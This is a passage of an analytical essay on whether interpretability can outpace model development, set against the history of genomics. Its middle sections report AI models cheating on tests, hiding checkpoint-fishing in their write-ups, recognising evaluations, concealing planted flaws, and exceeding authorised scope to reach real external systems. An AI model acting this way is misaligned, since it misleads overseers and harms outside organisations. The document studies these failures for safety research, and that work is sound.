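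The DeepMind team argued mainly that the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability is work that starts from measurable tasks linked to safety and uses whatever method solves them. It expected curiosity-driven basic science to get more attention than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. But the team didn't ask everyone to give up the ambitious work, and it conceded that basic science may bring rarer but larger successes. Its members disagree about how much of the field should pursue basic science.

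Some critics of the change think that demanding visible usefulness steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how mechanics or the theory of evolution would change the world. The DeepMind team lets researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found something that helps with a measurable task. Two weeks seems short for developing a new theory, but the team allows researchers to continue if they choose to do so deliberately.

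Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the ambitious aim within days of the announcement, arguing that researchers were finding simpler circuits and testing them more strictly. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. The researchers checked that a circuit could do the task when they froze everything outside it, and that the model failed without it.

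This is stronger evidence than a high-scoring label. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, so developers have little reason to build leading models this way. The work shows that some networks can be understood in fine detail, but not whether this is possible for the networks people use.

Another argument starts from the failures of testing. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the model before release, but the problem became clear only when users reported it. Ho makes a similar point through a comparison with medicine, where researchers can study how the body processes a drug as well as whether patients in a trial get better. Tests of behaviour do tend to miss faults that nobody thought to test for, but the argument would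 be stronger with an example of an internal scan that caught such a fault before users did.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had argued in May 2025 that the ambitious aim was misguided, because a large model can fill terabytes and there may be no explanation of it that is both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp. The neuron studies of autumn 2026 give some support to each side. If most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata estimates, they are simpler than many researchers feared. But inneratom-ai found that a single prediction takes more neurons in larger models, which suggests that an account of how neurons work together could still become unmanageably long.

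### How much of a model's behaviour can researchers trace?

The best-known figure for circuits comes from the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Anthropic researchers gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They replaced parts of a model with a substitute made of easier-to-interpret features, then graphed how the active features influenced each other and the answer.

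That figure is generous in some ways. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether the insight was satisfying. Even their successes explained only part of what the model did. The prompts were only a few dozen words long, yet a person needed several hours to understand the graph for one of them. When a substitute for a smaller model ran by itself, it chose the same next word as that model only about half the time, so the researchers had to add correction terms to the graphs for whatever the substitute left out.

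Explaining a quarter of short answers also means explaining much less than a quarter of what models do, because people increasingly give AI systems long tasks in which each step depends on the last. If researchers had an independent one-in-four chance of explaining each step, they would fully explain a five-step task about once in a thousand attempts (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001). The actual rate would probably be higher, since similar steps are likely to use similar mechanisms, but it would fall quickly as tasks got longer.

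Tracing circuits has become easier since then. Arora and colleagues, whose 2026 work compared neurons with autoencoder features, traced circuits directly through neurons, which avoids training a substitute. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model used a singular or plural verb. On questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer. But researchers had picked these tasks because they expected to find a clear mechanism. The results don't show what share of ordinary prompts the method could explain, so we can't use them to update the figure of a quarter.

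### Finding flaws that researchers planted

In a blind audit, one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so it can measure success without deciding what it means to understand a model. Amodei cites an early audit in which several teams found the flaw and some made good use of interpretability tools.

To create the flaw in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, researchers first trained a model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The documents claimed that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to avoid admitting that it did so. The model also exploited other biases from the documents that this training had never rewarded, which suggested that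 it had picked up a general aim of pleasing the grader as well as a set of separate habits. Three of the four teams found the flaw, with the training data to help them.

AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri, Samuel Marks and colleagues released in early 2026, makes it easier to compare methods that examine a model's internals with methods that don't. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent audits each model with different sets of tools, which lets researchers see which tools raise the agent's success rate.

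Tools that look inside the network helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only exchange text with the model. The most effective ones used a second language model to write varied prompts. Some tools gave good results by themselves but didn't improve the agent's performance. For example, a tool can produce the right clue among many irrelevant ones, and the agent may fail to recognise it.

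In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues reported an experiment that supports the same conclusion. They trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. One of the best ways to extract the secret was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, though generally less.

These comparisons may soon be out of date, because a better internal method could change the ranking. Later in 2026, the neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Planted flaws may also be a poor guide to natural ones, because a short course of special training could leave clearer traces inside a network than a fault that developed gradually. But researchers often train models with planted flaws to hide them, which makes the flaws harder to find by asking the model.

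Developers also audit models before release, without knowing whether there is anything to find, and describe the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reports a test in which the model omitted a made-up news item unfavourable to Anthropic from its answer while features related to deception were active. This was a good reason to look more closely, but it didn't prove that the model intended to deceive, because such features might also be active when a model suspects that someone is deceiving it. As with Sonnet 4.5, interpretability helped researchers make sense of a behavioural test.

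### Finding flaws that nobody planted

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the most serious evidence from that year. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

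Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, staff found transcripts from tests with internet access that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

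The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further case from a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

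In all these cases, people noticed the problem from what the model had done. One reason to start with text is that tracing takes so long. If tracing a short prompt takes a person three hours, tracing one prompt from each of 141,000 transcripts would take 423,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. Automation should greatly reduce that. Still, a tool that reliably detected most model problems would presumably have warned developers about this tendency before the models reached anyone else's systems.

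Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, shows what a developer currently relies on when it argues that its models are safe. The section on misalignment makes eight main claims. None of them is that researchers can read a model's aims from its internals, although evidence of that kind could enter through the company's alignment assessment. The third claim is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on:

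- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with adversarially designed training;
- the way it trained these particular models;
- its alignment assessment of them.

According to the report, each argument by itself makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. They could all fail if models recognise tests, because earlier models may have misled their assessors in the same way as the current ones. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

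Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

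Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters for the forecasts because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers will then need another reason to think their models are safe, such as reliable evidence about what happens inside them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds the same gap across the industry, where there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests that companies report.

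### Where each forecast stands in December 2026

| Statement | Kind | Due | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems (Amodei, for Anthropic) | Goal | 2027 | Behind |
| Interpretability is a reliable "MRI for AI" (Amodei) | Forecast | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet checkable |
| Researchers "figure it all out" (Ho) | Forecast | 2028 | Behind |
| A court calls an expert to explain a model's action (Ho) | Forecast | "A few years" from 2025 | Not yet checkable |
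| Companies deploy human-level AI before anyone deeply understands it (Nanda) | Forecast | No date | On track |
| Researchers pick up 90% of concepts 90% of the time (Nanda) | Goal | No date | Not yet checkable |

Anthropic is behind on its goal because the evidence that interpretability can detect problems is weak. The best audit tools in AuditBench don't look inside the network, and METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods as a whole would reveal a higher risk. The team's move away from full understanding doesn't count against the goal in the same way, because a team can detect problems without explaining the whole model. The goal is worded loosely enough that Anthropic could still claim success at the end of 2027, but a claim based on planted flaws would be much weaker than one based on problems nobody knew about beforehand.

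Twenty months have passed since Amodei made his bet, a third of the time to the earliest date he gave. He based it on the field's "current trajectory", which then meant finding features and tracing circuits between them. Researchers have since become less sure that autoencoder features are the right units, and have found that simpler methods often work better for detection. Those simpler methods could produce a diagnostic tool, so the bet may succeed through methods that Amodei didn't emphasise in 2025.

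His recent essays suggest that he doesn't expect the tool to arrive in time by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that AI systems that help build their successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He proposes slowing development, and thinks that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed the ability to look inside a model among several factors that determine whether people lose control of it. The same essay outlines five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and the pace of development, but none of them names interpretability. In 2025 he had thought it too early to require internal scans by law, because it wasn't clear what companies should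 be required to do.

Ho's forecast has about two years left. He expected researchers to need a new idea of a network's units, and his company has since argued for one, or at least for returning to an old one. If Cammarata's estimate holds up, researchers may be able to name the main job of most neurons in some models by 2028. But naming what neurons do, like labelling genes, doesn't explain how the parts produce the behaviour. To explain that too in the time left, researchers would have to go from explaining part of the mechanism behind some short answers to explaining nearly everything a model does. Nothing in the work on circuits so far suggests progress that fast.

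Nanda's pessimistic forecast has held so far, since companies have kept releasing more capable models that nobody deeply understands. This is weak support, because a forecast that something won't happen in time looks right until it does. Nanda has made an exception for AI systems that do interpretability research themselves, because he finds it hard to predict what would follow if they did thousands of years' worth of expert research in a data centre.

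## Which differences between cells and networks should change the pace?

Researchers can switch off part of a neural network and see the effect within seconds, while a geneticist who disables a gene in mice waits months. This is the best reason to expect interpretability to move faster than genomics did. But a large network has far more parts than a genome has genes, and its developers may replace it within a year, whereas yeast geneticists can still use what they learned in 1996. AI systems now do much of the routine work in both fields, but people still have to check it.

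### The price of switching off one part

To study a gene in mice, a laboratory edits embryos, breeds the animals until some inherit two disabled copies, and compares them with normal mice. This usually takes most of a year and often costs $10,000 or more. *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics*, a report on a symposium at the University of Chicago, says it takes months to years to establish what a single DNA variant does, whether researchers use mice, tests on cells or large CRISPR screens. Work in yeast is quicker because geneticists already have the knockout strains, but they still have to grow them.

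By a rough calculation, the equivalent test in a network costs a millionth as much as the mouse study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 8 billion weights and needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token. Switching off one neuron and running the model on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each therefore takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in 16 seconds, which costs about one cent if the chip rents for $2.50 an hour.

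At that rate, one chip could test all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's main processing blocks in 85 days, for about $5,000. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium took more than a decade to test about 8,000 genes. But the estimate for neurons excludes the time a researcher needs to choose texts that might reveal a neuron's role and work out what the change in the output means.

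The advantage also shrinks when parts can substitute for each other, because researchers then need to switch off parts in combination. The same model has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and testing them all at 16 seconds each would take one chip about 53,000 years. Yeast has only about 18 million pairs of genes, and geneticists have mapped the interactions across almost the whole genome. Interpretability researchers can use gradients to estimate the effects of many interventions at once, but these estimates are least reliable when effects don't simply add up.

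Networks also give less noisy results. Mice of the same strain still differ from each other, so a researcher needs about 64 knockout mice and 64 normal mice to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the typical variation between animals. A network with fixed settings gives almost exactly the same output every time, so a researcher can run the same text with and without a neuron and attribute the difference to that neuron. The researcher can also record every internal value without disturbing the network. Measuring the RNA in a single cell usually destroys the cell, so a biologist can't measure it again with a gene disabled.

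Researchers can even rerun a network's training with one change, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, whereas biologists can repeat evolution only on a small scale, mostly with microbes. But a leading language model costs far too much to retrain for an experiment, so most reruns use small models, and the results may not apply to large ones.

All these advantages depend on having the weights. Biologists put the human genome in public databases, while AI companies usually keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders work mainly on open models. Outsiders who get access may not be able to share what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative. Secrecy slows the field as a whole, even if a company's own researchers can work quickly.

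### How many parts are there to explain?

The 30 million features that Anthropic found in one model outnumber human protein-coding genes by about 1,500 to one. Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts, which would raise the ratio to 50,000 to one. Counting the 2.37 million candidate regulatory elements in ENCODE's registry along with the genes lowers the first ratio to about 13 to one.

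More parts mean more work, but automation can do much of it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the parts of a known circuit. For each part, the agent proposes several hypotheses, chooses experiments and studies the results, repeating these steps until it settles on an answer. It made an average of 14.2 calls to its experimental tools per part.

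At that rate, explaining 30 million features would take about 426 million calls. If each call took ten seconds, one agent would need 135 years, but a thousand agents working at once would need about seven weeks. The number of parts would have prevented this work if people had to do it by hand. Now it mainly adds expense, at least for explaining parts one at a time.

### What happens when the model changes?

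Biologists' 1997 explanation of a yeast gene still applies today, but interpretability researchers have less time to use what they learn about a particular model. METR published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (METR, 2026) and its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later (METR, 2026). The two models belong to different product lines, but researchers who want to understand a company's most capable model still have to switch to a new one often.

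A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers explain the remaining parts of a network at a rate *r* per year, so that the unexplained share shrinks by a factor *q* = e^(−*rT*) over *T* years. A new network then replaces the old one, and a share *c* of the knowledge carries over. If researchers had explained a share *x* of the old network, they start the new one at *cx*. Just before the next replacement, they have explained

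*x*′ = 1 − *q*(1 − *cx*)

After many replacements, this settles at the value where *x*′ equals *x*:

*x* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *cq*)

The table uses invented rates to give the result for networks that last six months (*T* = 0.5). At a rate of 0.5, researchers would in a full year explain about 39% of what remains unexplained.

| Research rate *r* | Nothing carries over (*c* = 0) | Half carries over (*c* = 0.5) | Most carries over (*c* = 0.9) |
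|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 22% | 36% | 74% |
| 1 a year | 39% | 56% | 87% |
| 2 a year | 63% | 77% | 95% |

If nobody replaced the network, researchers working at the slowest of these rates would raise the explained share above 95% in six years. With replacements every six months, they never reach 95%. Raising the carry-over from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the explained share from 36% to 74%, almost as much as making research four times faster, which increases it to 77%.

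The model optimistically treats the last parts as no harder than the first, which was not true of yeast genes. It also measures carry-over as a share of the new network, so if a new network has twice as many parts as the old one, *c* can't exceed 0.5, even when every old explanation still holds. But researchers may become more skilled with each network they study, which would raise *r* even if no labels carried over.

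### Features that recur across models

Language models trained separately share no ancestor, so researchers can't label their parts by homology. The models may still develop similar parts because they learn from similar text, much as birds and bats both evolved wings.

The evidence that findings carry over from one model to another is weakest for individual neurons. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same text in the other versions. If that is typical, a neuron's label will seldom apply to a model trained from scratch. This counts against using neurons as the unit for a lasting catalogue, even if they are easier to interpret than researchers once thought.

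Features and overall representations seem to recur more often. In 2025 Junxuan Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare a transformer, the usual type of language model, with Mamba, which has a different design, and found that most features were similar. The same year, Rishi Jha and colleagues studied embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. They learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without having the same text embedded by both models. The translations reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings. This suggests the models arrange texts in similar ways, but it doesn't show they process them with the same mechanisms.

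Circuits fall somewhere in between. In one of the best-studied tasks, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Haklay and colleagues list two published circuits for this task, both described in terms of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. The circuit in a small version of GPT-2 has 18 heads in six groups, and the one in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, has 14 heads in seven groups. Researchers recognised several of the same roles in both models, but they had to search each model separately for the heads that filled them.

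Researchers also risked assigning a familiar role to a component that didn't quite fit it. They had labelled one of the Pythia heads a "previous-token head", a type known from GPT-2 that attends mainly to the preceding token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Geneticists run the same risk when they copy a label from a gene's nearest relative.

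Models fine-tuned from the same original model are the closest counterpart to related species, and researchers can expect much more to carry over between them. But in 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found that a standard method for comparing a model before and after chat training wrongly classed many shared features as new. Researchers who trusted it would have underestimated how much knowledge they could reuse.

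The published studies support some convergence between separate models, but not the almost complete convergence that some people expect. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, asserts that models already converge this much and that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones. The studies measure similarity in different ways, and none reports *c*, the share of tested explanations that still holds in a company's next model. A reasonable guess is that *c* is high between versions of one model and well below 0.9 for labels of individual neurons in a model trained from scratch.

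### Models that recognise a test

Language models, unlike genes, can sometimes recognise an experiment. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as the likelier test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably higher for current ones.

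A model's ability to recognise tests can hide a fault almost completely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 0.8% of their tests, and would have a 45% chance of seeing none in 100 tests. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about one in 4,000.

The same problem can affect research on a model's parts. If a neuron matters only when the model treats a situation as real, switching it off during an obvious test may change nothing, just as some yeast genes may matter only outside the laboratory. This problem should affect a small fraction of parts, since a neuron that helps with grammar presumably does so in tests too. But those parts may be the ones that matter most for safety. Researchers can sometimes correct for the problem, as Anthropic did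 by steering Sonnet 4.5 away from treating its prompts as tests.

Models can also cheat on tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts to cheat. This matters for the pace of interpretability because researchers increasingly want such models to run their experiments.

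### AI that writes gene records

In genomics, AI labour has already closed much of the gap between what biologists have published and what databases record. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, used language models to write an account of how each human protein-coding gene works. One model reads the abstracts of papers about a gene and keeps only findings that rest on direct experiments. Another model is given only those findings and combines them into an account with a list of open questions. The system covered 19,293 genes, all but three, and extracted about 270,000 findings.

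UniProt, a leading protein database, had no substantial description of function for 4,321 of these genes. Affinage produced a usable account for 2,807 of them, or 65%. One example is *LENG8*, which helps to stop faulty RNA from leaving the cell's nucleus. All five papers on how it works appeared in 2025 and 2026, and UniProt's function entry for it was still empty. Curators have typically taken about four years to turn a published finding into an annotation, so a system that can reread the literature at any time removes a substantial delay.

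For another 1,896 genes, or 9.8%, Affinage produced no usable account. It missed some existing evidence, but Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that for most of these genes nobody has published experiments that show how they work. Reading more papers won't explain those genes. The 9.8% isn't directly comparable to the 18% of genes that lack reviewed GO annotations, because Affinage uses a different criterion.

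The quality checks relied mainly on another language model. It compared Affinage with UniProt on 14,590 genes and preferred Affinage in 99.1% of the cases in which it chose a winner, though this may partly reflect a bias toward fuller descriptions. It also found support in the abstracts for about 98% of the claims it checked, but an abstract can itself be wrong or overstated.

One of the tests shows how quickly this kind of work is improving. The correct response for 20 genes with no established mechanism was to write nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an account for 19 of them, while each of the three later versions did so for only one.

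### Can AI do the research itself?

Most of the network parts that interpretability studies have no literature for an AI system to read, so AI labour has to include experiments. There is reason to expect a lot from it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. In METR's original tests, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In a small METR trial, people used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as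 far as the others did in eight, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

Models do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models are still improving at such tasks, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those of the tasks OpenAI's models complete reliably inside the company.

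The closest test of a whole research project comes from Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training method, then comparing the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have adapted existing techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

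Both models reported success anyway. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them and Sol's left them out, so people had to check every result. An interpretability agent doing the same could try many texts, report only the few that supported its explanation, and add a convincing but false label to a catalogue.

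Even if AI could do research reliably, interpretability might not catch up, because AI would also speed up the development of new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3. In the turnover model, the explained share depends on *r* and *T* only through their product, so if AI doubles the pace of interpretability but halves the time between models, every figure in the table stays the same. AI labour raises the explained share only if it speeds up interpretability more than model development, or if it improves carry-over.

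### Is validation now the limit?

Many researchers expect AI to make hypotheses easy to generate, leaving validation as the bottleneck. In genomics this is already largely true. The Chicago symposium report notes that models can score the likely effect of every variant in the human genome within hours. In one project, researchers predicted which large DNA changes in children with heart defects would disrupt the folding of DNA in the nucleus. They then engineered stem cells to carry some of the changes and saw the predicted disruption, but confirming it took years.

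Running an experiment on a neural network is quick, so if validation is the bottleneck, it must be for other reasons. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) looked for those reasons in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small networks. Each network carries out a known program, such as counting or sorting, so the researchers knew the role of each main component. An agent observed a component, proposed a role for it and designed an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refuted the proposal, the agent could try again, with up to three attempts in total.

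| Model running the agent | Soundness of its test plans (0–2) | Code that ran without error | Quality of its final descriptions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 |

Apart from Qwen, the models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but they failed more often at testing them. In one network, a component recognised words typical of spam. An agent claimed that the component did this by combining information from earlier words, but the agent's planned test didn't check whether earlier words mattered.

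These results only partly support the claim. A hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong, and even the best descriptions scored only 0.59. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of networks whose overall task the agent described correctly fell by just 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. So the agent could reach some of the right answers without tests, but nobody could have known which answers were right. Many of the failures were ordinary programming errors, which newer models should make less often.

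Agents may skip tests if nobody requires them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task as often as their own agent did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

In a trial on a naturally trained model, AI models described the ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and human judges rated the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and none completely wrong. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions of the artificial networks, it got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that merely accompanied the answer for one of its causes.

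Researchers also have trouble judging agents on natural circuits because the published answers may be in the agents' training data. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the GPT-2 circuit for completing names, including the positions of heads, without running any experiment. To test whether their agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with random noise. Its answers got much worse only when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was using the evidence to some extent, but it may have filled in the gaps from memory.

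Haklay and colleagues' agent also did no better overall than a single request to Claude with a fixed set of results. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) did find that agents improved on one-shot labels when they tested competing explanations of individual features. The difference may come from the scoring, because Haklay and colleagues measured agreement with published explanations, which gives no credit for an explanation better than the published one.

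A test that doesn't need a human answer to compare against would avoid this problem. Haklay and colleagues tried one based on the idea that two attention heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and checked whether heads in the same group were more alike than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish sensible groupings from random ones automatically, but it can't show whether the description of a group is right.

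Better tools for looking inside networks have not yet solved the problem either. One such tool is the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that activation oracles and similar tools gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. Cammarata hopes neurons will be a better starting point, and proposes using agents to run experiments on them at a much larger scale.

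Until agents can validate their own work reliably, people will have to do some of the checking. If checking one label takes ten minutes, checking the labels for all 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take one person about 38 years of full-time work. Checking a random sample of 1,000 would take about a month and estimate the catalogue's overall error rate to within about three percentage points, which is good enough for many scientific purposes. But if only one neuron in 100,000 matters for a particular danger, the sample has a 99% chance of missing them all.

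## How much was possible before function was understood?

Doctors have treated diseases by acting on a single gene while biologists still couldn't explain thousands of others. Biologists wanted a complete account of the genome, but treatments seldom depended on it. The histories of a group of cholesterol drugs and a gene-edited treatment for sickle cell disease show how much biologists had to know before these treatments could be developed.

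### Two routes from a gene to a treatment

In 2003 Marianne Abifadel and colleagues studied French families with very high levels of LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries. Doctors knew of two genes that could cause the condition, but both looked normal in these families. *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors* recounts that the researchers traced the condition to a third gene, *PCSK9*, in which certain changes made the protein too active. A year later, experiments on mice showed part of the mechanism. Liver cells carry receptors that remove LDL from the blood, and mice that made extra PCSK9 had fewer of these receptors.

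The most useful evidence came from natural knockouts, people born with a disabled copy of the PCSK9 gene. In 2005 researchers reported that these people had unusually low LDL. *PCSK9 Inhibition* puts their LDL at 28% below normal and their risk of coronary artery disease at 88% below. They seemed otherwise healthy, so a drug company could expect blocking the protein to help patients without serious harm. Researchers worked out the protein's structure in 2007, and the first two drugs that block it, alirocumab and evolocumab, reached patients in 2015, according to *Biological and Biosimilar Medicines in Contemporary Pharmacotherapy for Metabolic Syndrome*. That was 12 years after the first genetic link.

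The drugs lower LDL by about 60%. Among people already taking statins, they reduce the risk of heart attacks and similar events by 15%, or 1.5 to 1.6 percentage points (*The discovery of PCSK9 as a pivotal point*). About 65 people therefore have to take the drug for the length of a trial to prevent one such event. Natural knockouts benefit much more, probably because they have had low cholesterol since birth, so the genetic evidence correctly indicated the direction of the drugs' effect but not its size.

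A label based on homology would have been misleading for PCSK9. The protein belongs to a family of enzymes that cut other proteins, but it lowers the number of receptors without cutting them. *The PCSK9 discovery, an inactive protease with varied functions* explains that PCSK9 attaches to a receptor and causes the cell to destroy that receptor. Researchers are still adding to the list of what PCSK9 does, and have also linked it to viral infections and to the immune system's response to cancer.

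Sickle cell disease took longer, even though biologists had known for decades that a change in a haemoglobin gene causes it by distorting red blood cells. Doctors had noticed that the disease is milder in people who keep making fetal haemoglobin, but they didn't know what switches off its production after birth. In 2007 researchers compared the DNA of people with different amounts of fetal haemoglobin and found a link to *BCL11A* (*Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation*). Biologists had known this gene from cancers of the immune system. A study of 4,305 Sardinians also found the link (*The Molecular Pathology of Non-Malignant Haematological Disease*).

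An association of this kind gives a location in the genome without explaining what happens there. *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* notes that researchers still had to work out what the gene did and find something they could target. In 2008 they showed that its protein represses fetal haemoglobin, and in 2011 they corrected the disease in mice by disabling the gene. In 2013 they found an enhancer of the gene, and by 2019 they knew that cutting a single binding site in it was enough to raise fetal haemoglobin. The gene-edited treatment Casgevy, which cuts that site, was approved in late 2023, 16 years after the first link.

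*Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* describes a more recent study of why such a small cut has such a large effect. The enhancer helps keep the surrounding DNA folded in a way that protects the gene from silencing, and the cut removes this protection. Casgevy also leaves the faulty haemoglobin gene unchanged. Most gene-editing treatments in development for these blood disorders do the same, according to *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells*.

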